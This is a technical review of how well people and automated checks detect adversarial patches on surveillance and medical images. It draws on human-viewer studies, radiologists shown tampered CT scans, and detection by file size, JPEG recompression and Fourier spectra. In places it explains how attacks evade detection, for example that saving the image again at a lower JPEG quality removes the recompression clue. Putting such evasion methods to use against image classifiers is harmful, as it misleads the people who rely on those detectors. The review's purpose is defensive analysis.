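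Duan and colleagues report no results for untouched photographs, so the 80.7% is hard to interpret. People judge some real photographs unnatural, just as Bai and colleagues' viewers marked some images that had no patch. AdvCam would be almost undetectable if the same participants had accepted only 82% of untouched photographs as natural, but fairly easy to detect if they had accepted 98%.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for studies of this kind, deals with the problem by having every participant rate both real and modified images. It also includes six attention checks among the 106 images. Some show an obviously altered picture, and others tell the participant to choose a particular answer. A participant who fails two or more counts as inattentive. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues describe such checks, although both recruited their viewers online. Careless answers would tend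 to make a conspicuous patch seem less conspicuous than it is.

Other researchers have asked only how natural a patch looks. The survey in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) had 114 participants and included ranking three patches at a time from most to least natural. Some participants ranked generated patches above real images. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), participants rated how natural patches looked from 1 to 7. In both studies, participants judged the researchers' own patches more natural than earlier ones. These results don't show whether people would spot the patches, since a picture of a dog could be rated 7 and still be easy to notice on the wing of a parked aircraft.

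The two measures agree more closely when viewers see the patch in place. In a second survey, with 103 answer sheets, Bai and colleagues asked people to grade four versions of an image from 1 (least natural) to 4 (most natural). The untouched version averaged 3.5, their own patch 3.1, PS-GAN 1.9 and the Google patch 1.6. The detection study produced the same order, probably because a patch that clashes with its surroundings looks less natural and is easier to notice.

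### A clean image alongside

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made patches that hardly look like patches. Their method looks for an area that matters to the classifier and is textured, so that people are less likely to notice changes there. It then adjusts the existing pixels while trying to keep their base colour. The altered area is a square covering 14% of the image, much larger than Bai and colleagues' patch, but it looks more like a faint perturbation confined to one region than like a sticker.

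Dutta and Zhang showed 28 participants 20 pairs of images each, with one attacked and one clean image per pair. Ten of the attacked images came from their own method and ten from an older one, which caps the change to any pixel in the square at 16 of 255 levels. Participants could say that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of the pairs that used Dutta and Zhang's method and 94.5% of those that used the older one.

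All 28 viewers had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. They were the closest to specialists of any viewers in these studies, but their knowledge did not enable them to see the new patches. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown how much their knowledge helped with the older ones.

The 4.2% partly reflects the answers available to participants. Someone who was unsure could say that both images looked clean, whereas someone forced to pick one would be right half the time by chance. The figure therefore measures how often participants were both confident enough to pick one image and correct. It does not give a $d'$ and is not comparable with the 36.96% from Bai and colleagues' study. The conspicuous squares in half of the pairs may also have made the subtler ones seem clean by contrast.

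The older method and Duan and colleagues' faint perturbation can be compared because both capped the change at 16 levels. Viewers who saw such images singly judged them natural 77.3% of the time, but viewers who saw them beside a clean image picked out 94.5% of them. The clean image probably explains much of the gap, although the viewers and the shape of the altered area also differed. Operators who watch the same airfield every day can make a similar comparison with yesterday's frame, where a new pattern on a wing would show up as a change.

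An airfield frame is a harder test in other ways. The small patch in the aircraft study covered about one ten-thousandth of an image tile, while Bai and colleagues' patches covered nearly 190 times that share of the picture. An operator can zoom in, but only after deciding where to look. All the viewers saw patches that researchers had added digitally. Bai and colleagues and Duan and colleagues also photographed printed patches, but tested those photographs only on classifiers.

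### From an odd pattern to a suspected attack

Bai and colleagues told their viewers in the instructions that synthetic patches existed. An operator who notices a colourful sheet on an aircraft still has to suspect that somebody put it there to mislead the software, when it might be a maintenance cover, a tarpaulin or a unit's marking. Brown and colleagues remark that people may take a patch for art, and an operator can likewise see a patch clearly and do nothing about it.

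*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) goes a step further and tests whether people can guess how a machine will label a picture. The experimenters told participants about a machine that names what it sees but sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to choose the answer they thought it had given. One of the experiments used 22 images with noise confined to one area. The title is the overall conclusion, but participants had a large hint because they knew these pictures had led a machine to surprising answers. An operator would have to work that out unaided.

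The detector's output can also hint at an attack. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, designed an attack that stops a detector from boxing anything in the frame. They point out that this could easily raise suspicion if the detector normally boxes people and ordinary vehicles. A patch that hides one aircraft leaves a narrower clue, because the aircraft is plainly visible but has no box, while its neighbours do. An operator can tell that something is wrong without knowing about patches, but only if they see the frame.

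In video, flickering detections may also reveal a patch. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues consider a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, and an operator might wonder why the box around it was flickering. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the misses would probably come in longer runs, and the box could disappear for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

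### What operators get to see

Van Lier and colleagues also make the most direct claim about trained operators. They overlaid a faint pattern on video of military and civilian vehicles, mostly from infrared cameras. They call the pattern a patch, although it covers the whole frame. After comparing several strengths and viewing the results themselves, they chose a maximum change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. At that strength, the pattern reduced the detector's average precision from 0.59 to 0.03 in one test.

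Van Lier and colleagues think that untrained people would not notice the pattern but that trained operators might, because it adds fine detail that a camera's optics would normally keep out of the picture. They tested neither group, so this is conjecture. The reasoning also applies better to a pattern inserted into the file than to a printed patch.

Training helps people read difficult images. The RAND report shows radar pictures of military vehicles and notes that a specialist analyst can tell them apart but a layperson probably cannot. An analyst who knows what an ordinary wing looks like at a given resolution should also be quicker to notice an odd one. But analysts get that experience from looking at aircraft and vehicles, and few have probably seen many adversarial patches.

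Operators' workload may matter more than their eyesight in spotting patches. Van Lier and colleagues describe continuously searching camera streams as tedious and exhausting, and note that a limited number of operators have to follow several streams alongside other tasks. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues analyse a scenario in which people mainly confirm the detector's finds, as in the arrangement that Adhikari and colleagues exploited. Unless a statistical alert prompts these people to look, how soon they discover the attack depends on what Zhang's team calls "luck and spot check frequency".

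A simple calculation shows how much luck that involves. Suppose that operators look at a random share $s$ of the frames in which the detector found nothing, and that they notice the patch with probability $h$ when they look at it. If the patch appears in $n$ frames, the chance that they find it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - sh)^n$$

With a spot-check rate of 1% and a patch as noticeable as the Google patch, $h$ is about 0.94 and the chance of spotting the patch in a single frame is below 1%. If the patched aircraft appears in 100 frames, the chance of spotting it at least once rises to 61%. That chance is 31% for a patch that blends in as well as Bai and colleagues' patch, for which $h$ is 0.37. The formula treats frames as independent, which is reasonable for frames from different days but not for frames a second apart, since someone who overlooks a patch once will probably overlook it again.

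Spot checks therefore work best against a patch that stays in place for a long time. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that defenders need to find an attack only once, because they can then train the model on that example and remove the weakness. They estimate that updated software would take days or weeks to develop and hours to distribute. They also advise having staff watch for patterns in the detector's failures, which staff can do without recognising the patch. Their scenario is hypothetical, and they did not test any of this on operators.

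### Radiologists and tampered scans

Researchers have tested medical professionals who examine images for a living. For *CT-GAN* (2019), they built software that adds lung tumours to three-dimensional hospital scans or removes them. The software cuts out a small cube of the scan, has an image generator redraw the middle, and pastes the cube back. Rescaling the cube blurs it, so the software adds noise that matches the rest of the scan. Without this noise, an inspector comparing fine detail would have found the altered region too smooth, whereas most adversarial patches have too much fine detail.

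Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans, spending about ten minutes per scan. The researchers had added cancers to 30 scans and removed them from another 30, but did not tell the radiologists. The radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings of the 20 untouched scans. They reported the false cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancers, and missed the removed cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancers removed.

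The radiologists were skilled at diagnosis, but when the researchers asked afterwards, only one recalled anything abnormal, some noise near one of the removed cancers. The researchers suggest the cause was inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on another task. Experience did not clearly help either. The more experienced the radiologist, the more malignant they rated the false cancers, though three people are too few to establish a trend.

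The researchers then told the same radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the tampering in 20 scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 70% for added cancers, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones. (These are the paper's own averages, which differ slightly from the counts of readings.) One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that identified several of the fakes. But the radiologists were right only 61% of the time when judging whether a cancer was real or fake, and only 39% when judging whether the software had removed one. Both figures include verdicts on genuine cases. Together, the three radiologists correctly identified only two removals. They also had little confidence in their answers and often raised false alarms.

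A warning therefore helped noticeably with things that somebody had added. A patch is also an addition, so there is some reason to tell operators about patches and show them examples. The comparison is fairest for blended patches, because the software was designed to deceive people as well as machines. An attacker who uses something like the Google patch doesn't try to hide it from people, and radiologists would presumably have noticed a brightly coloured square in a scan of a lung even without a warning.

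### Searching for something that is rarely there

Even the warned radiologists had favourable conditions, because half of their 20 scans were fakes. More than half of the images in Bai and colleagues' study carried a patch, and every pair in Dutta and Zhang's study contained an attack. An operator might look at frames for years without seeing an attack, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see.

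*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the standard result from experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also occurs with targets that stand out, such as a horizontal line among vertical ones, so a patch's bright colours would not necessarily prevent it.

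Professional training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that experiments have found it in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity may not explain all of these misses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four women in every 1,000 screened for breast cancer have it, and adversarial patches are presumably much rarer among surveillance frames.

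Part of the explanation is the threshold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "nothing there" sometimes get into the habit and give that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. In their experiment, 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Either explanation would fit an operator who has looked at hundreds of clean airfields during a shift.

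These experiments still overstate how well an operator would do in one respect, because the participants knew what they were looking for. An operator who is counting aircraft is not searching for patches, just as the radiologists were not searching for the anomaly before they were warned. Operators who were told about patches would search for them, but they would be looking for something very rare.

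Attempts to make people better at such searches have had little success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that increased the share of rare targets found was adding occasional bursts of frequent targets, during which people got feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms. A surveillance team could copy it by running short sessions with known patched frames, but would then have to follow up more clean frames. Planting single test images among the real ones looks no more promising. According to the full title of the breast-screening study, this did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

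## Does a patch change how well an image compresses?

A noisy patch makes a losslessly compressed file slightly larger and a smooth patch makes it slightly smaller, but ordinary photographs differ in size by far more than that. Lossy compression offers a better clue, because JPEG rounds an image in a particular way and a patch pasted in afterwards lacks that rounding. This clue is absent from a photograph of a printed patch.

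### How PNG stores an image

PNG, whose current standard is W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (2025), stores an image in two steps. The encoder (the program that writes the file) first predicts each pixel from those already stored and keeps only the remainder, the true value minus the prediction. It then compresses the remainders with DEFLATE, a general-purpose method.

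The *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2* defines five filters for the first step. "None" makes no prediction. "Sub" predicts that a pixel will equal its left neighbour, "Up" the one above, and "Average" the mean of those two. "Paeth" adds the left and upper neighbours, subtracts the upper-left one, and predicts whichever of the three is closest to the result. The encoder can pick a different filter for each row, and it handles red, green and blue separately.

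Suppose a row of pixels in a photo of concrete has the brightness values 118, 119, 119, 120, 121 and 121. After the first pixel, "Sub" leaves the remainders 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. DEFLATE replaces repeated sequences with short pointers to an earlier copy and gives common values short codes. If nearly all the remainders are 0 or 1, each takes one or two bits instead of eight.

A row of noise might contain the values 37, 201, 90, 14 and 180. PNG adds 256 to negative remainders, so "Sub" leaves 164, 145, 180 and 166, which are no easier to store than the original values. If every brightness value is equally likely and unrelated to its neighbours, the same is true of every remainder. DEFLATE then finds no value much more common than the rest and hardly any repeats, so each value still needs 8 bits and each colour pixel needs 24. A cleverer lossless method would do no better on average, because each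 of the $256^n$ possible rows of $n$ values needs its own file, and there are fewer than $256^n$ files shorter than $n$ bytes.

Fine detail alone does not make a file large. A one-pixel checkerboard has the greatest possible contrast between neighbouring pixels, but its remainders repeat, so it compresses to almost nothing. DEFLATE looks back only 32,768 bytes, which is about 11 rows of a colour image 1,000 pixels wide, so it can miss a pattern that repeats further down the image.

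The choice of PNG probably matters little. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) uses PNG size to estimate the complexity of whole image collections, and repeats the measurement with four other compression tools. The order of the collections was similar each time, with rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. The choice could matter more for single frames, because a collection averages out the peculiarities of individual images.

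### How much a patch adds to the file

Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel frame compresses to 12 bits per pixel, half its uncompressed size, giving a 1.5 MB file. A 100 × 100 pixel patch of pure noise needs 24 bits per pixel, or 30 kB, and replaces background that took up 15 kB, so the file grows by 15 kB, or 1%. A smooth patch of the same size that needs only 8 bits per pixel takes up 10 kB, so the file shrinks by 5 kB.

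In general, if the patch covers a share $a$ of the frame and needs $b_p$ bits per pixel where the background needs $b_s$, the file size $S$ changes by

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = a\left(\frac{b_p}{b_s} - 1\right)$$

Whether an inspector would notice the change in file size depends on how much clean files vary. If their standard deviation is 300 kB, or 20% of the average size, the noise patch increases the file size by 0.05 standard deviations. An alarm that flags 1% of clean frames would then flag only 1.1% of patched ones. Its threshold would be about 47% above the average size, so a noise patch would have to cover nearly half the frame to set it off half the time. The small patch in the aircraft study covered about one ten-thousandth of an image tile, so even if it were pure noise, it would increase the file size by only 0.0005 standard deviations.

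The 12 bits and the 20% are assumptions, but a 20% spread is easy to believe because lossless files store the camera's noise along with the scene. Suppose the noise in each colour channel has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels out of 255. "Sub" subtracts one noisy pixel from another, which raises the standard deviation to $2\sqrt{2}$, and storing such a remainder takes about

$$\log_2\!\left(2\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2\pi e}\right) \approx 3.5 \text{ bits}$$

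That comes to nearly 11 bits per colour pixel, so noise alone could account for most of the 12 bits. If the noise doubles at dusk, each channel needs one more bit per pixel, and the frame grows by about 375 kB, 25 times as much as the patch adds.

Pure noise is also the attacker's worst case, because real patches contain blocks of colour, which are easier to predict and so compress better. A patch that needed 12 bits per pixel would leave the file size unchanged, however odd it looked. A patch's sharp border adds little, only 1.2 kB even if each of the roughly 400 border pixels needed an extra 24 bits.

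### Comparing like with like

File size is useful if the inspector has an untouched copy of the same image, because any difference in size must then come from an alteration. But with that copy, the inspector can subtract one image from the other, which also shows where the change is. A printed patch is already in the scene when the photo is taken, so no untouched copy exists.

A fixed camera gives the inspector similar frames to compare. If their sizes vary by only 1%, the noise patch increases the file size by one standard deviation instead of 0.05. But other changes in the scene also affect file size. An aircraft that fills 5% of the frame and needs 2 bits per pixel more than the concrete it covers adds 12.5 kB, almost as much as the patch. A drone that flies over a different part of the airfield each time doesn't provide similar frames to compare.

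The inspector can also cut the frame into 100 tiles of 100 × 100 pixels and compress each separately. An average tile takes up 15 kB, so a noise patch that exactly fills one doubles its size. However, each clean tile is another chance of a false alarm. To flag only 1% of clean frames, the inspector can tolerate a false alarm in only about one tile in 10,000. The results below assume bell-shaped variation in file size, with the same spread for clean and patched images:

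| What the inspector compares | Assumed spread of clean sizes | Increase from the noise patch | Patched frames found if 1% of clean frames raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames of different scenes | 20% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Frames from a fixed camera | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Tiles in a varied scene | 40% | 100% | 11% |
| Tiles in a more uniform scene | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Tiles in the uniform scene, with the patch split evenly between four | 20% | 25% each | 3% |

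Tiles help a lot if the clean ones are alike, as they might be over bare tarmac, and much less if some show grass or parked vehicles. How the patch lines up with the tiles matters just as much. Overlapping the tiles by half would guarantee that at least 56% of the patch falls in one of them, but would require about four times as many tiles. Checks that measure entropy window by window have the same advantage and the same problem with false alarms.

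### What researchers have measured

A literature search found no study that tests PNG file size as a detector of adversarial patches. The closest measurements are for perturbations that cover the whole image. In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial examples contain extra information that the network has not learned to ignore, so attacked images should be less predictable than clean ones. They tested this on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

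They used three attacks. FGSM shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that works. Wang and colleagues recorded the average file size, first as saved and then after strong lossy compression, apparently JPEG at quality 20:

| Images | Attack | Size as saved (bytes) | Size after lossy compression (bytes) |
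|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 989 | 431 |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1,690 (+71%) | 504 (+17%) |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 1,655 (+67%) | 510 (+18%) |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 1,159 (+17%) | 437 (+1.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1,846 | 741 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2,717 (+47%) | 872 (+18%) |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 1,880 (+1.9%) | 743 (+0.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 1,851 (+0.2%) | 742 (+0.03%) |

All the attacks made the files larger on average, but the two designed to make the smallest change had almost no effect on the file size of photographs. The images of digits have blank backgrounds, where even a faint pattern takes up extra space. A photograph's texture already takes up space, so the same change adds proportionally less. This suggests that file size would detect patches better over bare concrete than over vegetation.

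We cannot tell from the averages how often an inspector would be right, because Wang and colleagues do not report how much clean files varied. They suggest compression only as a possible prefilter, a low-compute first test for selecting images for closer inspection, and leave its development to future work.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, made adversarial images with smaller file sizes than the originals. Their attack removes detail instead of adding a pattern. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into the strengths of a set of wave patterns, and rounds those strengths. An optimiser chooses how coarsely to round each strength so that the image loses detail the classifier needed.

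AdvDrop shrank the files of two example images by 15% and 7%. At its strongest setting, it shrank files by 36% on average and fooled the classifier on all 2,000 test images when any wrong answer counted as success. Images from PGD, a standard attack that adds a perturbation in small repeated steps, became larger. An inspector who looks only for unusually large files would miss AdvDrop. One who also looked for small files would still have difficulty, because a 36% reduction is only 1.8 standard deviations under the 20% standard deviation assumed earlier. However, AdvDrop changes the whole image, and a plainly painted wing would have little detail to remove.

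In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues propose no check based on file size, compression or spatial frequency. They recommend running the detector on enlarged and reduced copies of a frame and having a person look when the results disagree, since a patch seldom works at every size. Their closest equivalent to a file check was plotting statistical features of voice recordings. Crude tampering, such as added static, formed separate clusters, but an optimised attack was much harder to distinguish from clean speech.

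### Saving a JPEG again

JPEG permanently rounds image data, which leaves a trace that PNG does not. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) pointed out that an adversarially perturbed image is unlikely to be one that JPEG could have produced. It tried to repair such images by saving them as JPEGs, which often undid weak FGSM perturbations but failed as the perturbations grew stronger. This mismatch with JPEG's output can also help an inspector locate a pasted patch.

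Like AdvDrop, JPEG converts each block of 8 × 8 pixels into the strengths of wave patterns. It divides each strength $F$ by a step size $s$ and stores only the nearest whole number:

$$F_q = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{F}{s}\right)$$

When the software opens the file, it multiplies $F_q$ by $s$, so every strength becomes a multiple of the step. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

Suppose the camera saved an airfield photograph as a JPEG with a step of 10 for one wave pattern, so a strength of 47 in the tarmac was rounded to 50. The attacker pastes in a patch with a strength of 47 for the same pattern and saves the result losslessly. If the inspector then saves a test copy as a JPEG with the same step, the tarmac stays at 50 while the patch moves from 47 to 50. Apart from small errors in converting back to whole pixel values, only the patch changes.

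Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, built a defence partly on this effect. PAD saves the suspect image again at several quality settings $Q_r$ and computes the recompression error at every pixel:

$$D(x,y,Q_r) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[f(x,y,i) - f_{Q_r}(x,y,i)\big]^2$$

Here $f$ is the pixel value before saving, $f_{Q_r}$ is the value after saving at quality $Q_r$, and $c$ is the number of colour channels. The background changes least when $Q_r$ is close to the quality at which it was first saved. If the patch also has a JPEG history, it changes least at its own earlier quality. Trying several values of $Q_r$ makes it more likely that one will separate the patch from the background.

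Error level analysis is an older version of this check from image forensics. *Deep Localization of Mixed Image Tampering Techniques* (2019) describes saving a copy of the image at a slightly lower quality, such as 90, subtracting the copy from the original, and displaying the size of the difference as a brightness map. According to *Scientific Image Tampering Detection Based On Noise Inconsistencies* (2020), a region altered at a different JPEG quality stands out on the map because it loses a different amount of information than the rest of the image.

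Accounts of error level analysis differ on whether an altered region should look brighter or darker. *Deep Localization of Mixed Image Tampering Techniques* says that regions of lower original quality should be the brightest, whereas Jing and colleagues expect the error to be smallest wherever the new quality matches the old one. The arithmetic in the airfield example fits Jing and colleagues' account better. A test copy with a step of 16 moves both strengths to 48. The tarmac now changes by 2 and the patch by only 1, so the patch is darker than its surroundings. An inspector should therefore look for a region that is either brighter or darker than the rest.

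Texture alone can create differences. A plain grey area has almost no wave patterns to round, so it changes little whatever its history. Speckle that has never been through JPEG has many wave patterns with strengths between multiples of the step $s$, and rounding them gives an average squared error of about $s^2/12$. A smooth pasted patch can therefore go unnoticed, while a detailed area of grass may stand out if the test quality does not match its history. Jing and colleagues smooth and rescale the error map to reduce the influence of texture.

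An attacker can also remove the clue by saving the finished image as a JPEG at a lower quality. In the example, a step of 16 rounds both 50 and 47 to 48, so no later test can tell them apart. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) reports the same limit for a more exact method, which tests whether each block could have come from the claimed sequence of compressions. The method found every altered block without error when there was no further compression, but found none when the second compression was stronger than the first.

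Detection may still be possible when compression is milder. In *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes*, Korus (2018) tested forensic methods on foreign content inserted into a JPEG and saved at a different quality. He varied the settings to find where the methods could be reliable. A surveillance team that receives its images through several services would have to run similar tests on its own files, since each service may compress them again.

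### How PAD combines two clues

Recompression error can flag a harmless label or a software-generated timestamp as easily as a patch. PAD therefore also measures how much each region has in common with its surroundings. Jing and colleagues reason that neighbouring parts of a real scene usually resemble each other, even in complicated scenes, whereas a patch comes from somewhere else.

They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one window of pixels reduces uncertainty about another:

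$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the frequencies of values $a$ and $b$ in the two windows, and $p(a,b)$ is how often they occur together. Two half-black, half-white windows share 1 bit if their layouts are identical, because each fully predicts the other, and 0 bits if their layouts are unrelated. PAD slides a window across the image, compares it at each position with the windows above, below, left and right, and averages the four results.

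Two plain grey windows also share 0 bits of information, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. On an airfield, a search for regions that share little information would therefore pick out bare concrete as well as patches.

The paper's formula also works in the opposite direction from its explanation. It gives a region more heat the more information it shares, so a patch unrelated to its surroundings should come out cold. The formula may omit a final inversion, or it may work because estimates of shared information from small windows are too high. Two unrelated windows of 32 × 32 random greys provide 1,024 pairs of values, spread over 65,536 possible combinations, so nearly every pair occurs only once, which looks like a strong association. The estimate is about 5.6 bits, although the true value is zero. For noisy concrete with only eight grey levels, it stays below 0.1 bits. If this is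 why the formula works, the clue is largely another measure of fine detail.

PAD rescales the two maps to the same range and averages them. It selects the 20% of pixels with the highest averages, removes isolated specks and fills small holes. As Zheng and colleagues note, PAD also relies on a separate segmentation model, which divides the image into objects and surfaces. PAD blacks out any segment that lies more than half inside the selected area, then passes the image to the detector. Because PAD selects 20% of the pixels in every image, including clean ones, it depends on the later steps to discard pixels selected from clean images.

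Jing and colleagues tested the two clues, recompression and mutual information, separately against five digital patches aimed at the detector YOLOv8n. The detector's AP@0.5 was between 76% and 90% with recompression alone, and between 74% and 87% with mutual information alone. Recompression did better on four patches, and the two were almost equal on the fifth. Compared with recompression alone, using both raised AP by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two patches but made little difference on the others. The experiment measured how well the detector recovered, so it does not show how often either clue would wrongly flag a clean frame.

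### Does the clue survive printing and photographing?

A camera compresses a printed patch and the aircraft beneath it together, so they share one compression history in the photograph. Even if the patch file was a JPEG before printing, the printer and camera change its pixel values. Jing and colleagues accept that recompression error may become weaker in this case, and write that mutual information then does better.

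They also tested PAD on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed patches designed to make detectors find objects that are not there. With PAD in place, the attacks succeeded 2.27% of the time. That result comes from both clues and the segmentation model, so it is not evidence that recompression error can still reveal a patch after it has been printed and photographed.

*Signals Are All You Need* (Bunzel, Frick and colleagues, 2024) gives separate results for two versions of a detector. One uses error level analysis, a recompression check. The other uses Haralick texture features, which summarise how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. Both versions divide the resulting map into suspicious and ordinary regions, then fill in the suspicious ones so that the model can process the image correctly.

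They tested digital patches on everyday photographs and digital stickers on pictures of faces, and then used APRICOT and MS COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs, for the real-world test:

| Test | Accuracy with error level analysis | Accuracy with texture features |
|---|---|---|
| Digital patches on everyday photographs | 93% | 86% |
| Digital stickers on faces | 86% | 67% |
| Real-world photographs | 80% | 81% |

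Error level analysis was clearly ahead on digital patches but lost its lead on real-world photographs, which would be expected if the camera had removed the difference in compression history. It still reached 80% there, so it must have responded to something else, possibly fine detail. Intricate patterns lose more in rounding than plain surfaces do, even when both have the same compression history.

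The choice of images is another possible explanation. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so the clean images presumably came from MS COCO. The two collections differ in their cameras and in how the files were saved, and a compression check could detect those differences instead of the patch. A fairer test would compare photographs of the same scenes, taken with the same camera, with and without a patch.

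An accuracy of 80% would also be poor for surveillance. If half the test images were clean and the errors were split evenly between clean and patched images, the false-positive rate would be 20%, or 200 false alarms in every 1,000 clean frames. Bunzel and colleagues' method marks a region, so an operator could dismiss many of these alarms at a glance.

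## Can the Fourier spectrum of a whole image reveal a patch?

The Fourier spectrum of a whole image is unlikely to reveal a small patch. The patch adds little to the image's total fine detail, which varies much more from one ordinary scene to another. Researchers have reported detection rates well above 90% for spectral checks, but mainly for strong perturbations that cover every pixel. The best evidence that these checks can find a local pattern comes from studies of backdoor triggers pasted into small photographs.

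### The steps of the check

1. Split the image into its red, green and blue channels.
2. Compute the two-dimensional Fourier transform $F(u,v)$ of each channel.
3. Take the log magnitude, $S(u,v) = \log(1 + |F(u,v)|)$. The logarithm stops the very strong coarse waves from swamping the weak fine ones.
4. Keep every value of $S$, or divide the frequencies into bands and add up the energy $|F(u,v)|^2$ in each band.
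5. Feed these numbers to a simple classifier that has already learned from labelled clean and attacked images, and flag the image if its score exceeds a threshold.

Logistic regression is a common choice of classifier. It gives each number $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the image is an attack:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels produces 3,072 Fourier magnitudes, but a tile of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels produces more than three million. A modest training set is too small to determine a weight for each one. An inspector of airfields would therefore have to use the total energy in each frequency band, or first shrink the tile, which would remove much of the fine detail.

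### Magnitude, phase and location

Each Fourier coefficient records the strength of a wave, called its magnitude, and where the wave's crests fall, called its phase. A row of four pixels with the brightness values 200, 40, 40 and 40 has Fourier magnitudes of 320, 160, 160 and 160. If the bright pixel moves to third place, the magnitudes stay the same, and only the phases of two coefficients change.

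The same holds for a patch on a blank background. On a real background, with spectrum $F_b$, a patch with spectrum $F_p$ gives

$$|F_b + F_p|^2 = |F_b|^2 + |F_p|^2 + 2|F_b||F_p|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the difference in phase between the two. The last term does depend on the patch's position, but the inspector sees only the sum and does not know $F_b$. The information about location is mostly in the phases, mixed up with the layout of everything else in the scene. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the wavelet amplitudes of optimised patches, chose wavelets over the Fourier transform for this reason.

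### Results for whole-image perturbations

In one of the best-known tests, *SpectralDefense* (2021), Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues attacked photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32-pixel images. They kept the attacked images that fooled the network and paired each with its clean original. They then trained a separate logistic-regression detector for each attack, using the Fourier magnitudes without taking their logarithm.

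On CIFAR-10, the detector was right 98.1% of the time for FGSM, 93.6% for PGD and 93.5% for BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. For BIM, the published precision and recall imply that it flagged 6.5% of clean images. It was right only 59.0% of the time for DeepFool and 54.7% for Carlini–Wagner, which make smaller changes, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. When it used phase instead of magnitude, the detection rate was between 50.5% and 52.8% for every attack.

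Harder and colleagues also tested parts of the spectrum separately. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. For BIM, the AUC was 53.8% with what they call the lowest quarter of frequencies, 59.0% with the highest quarter, and at least 98% with each of the two middle quarters. They concluded that attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies.

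That conclusion is doubtful because their bands run from 0 to 32, while an image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles across. The band numbers may be positions in the transform's output, where the second half mirrors the first. If so, the "highest" quarter would contain the coarsest waves again, and the two middle quarters would contain the finest. This would explain why the outer quarters gave similar results and mean that the detector relied on fine detail after all.

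A second version of Harder and colleagues' detector examined the Fourier spectra of the network's internal layers and was about 86% accurate on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. But it needs access to the network and checks the network's response instead of the image. They left adaptive attacks as an open question.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that researchers use as a standard test of robustness. The paper reported a "detection accuracy" of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. These figures are the share of attacked images that the detector caught and don't account for false alarms.

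The false-positive rate can be worked out from the published F1 scores. With $TP$ attacked images caught, $FN$ missed and $FP$ clean images flagged,

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The table assumes that half of the test images were clean:

| Largest change to any pixel | CIFAR-10: attacked images flagged | CIFAR-10: clean images flagged | ImageNet: attacked images flagged | ImageNet: clean images flagged |
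|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 4% | 99% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 13% | 91% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 95% | 28% | 72% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 77% | 41% | 56% | 55% |

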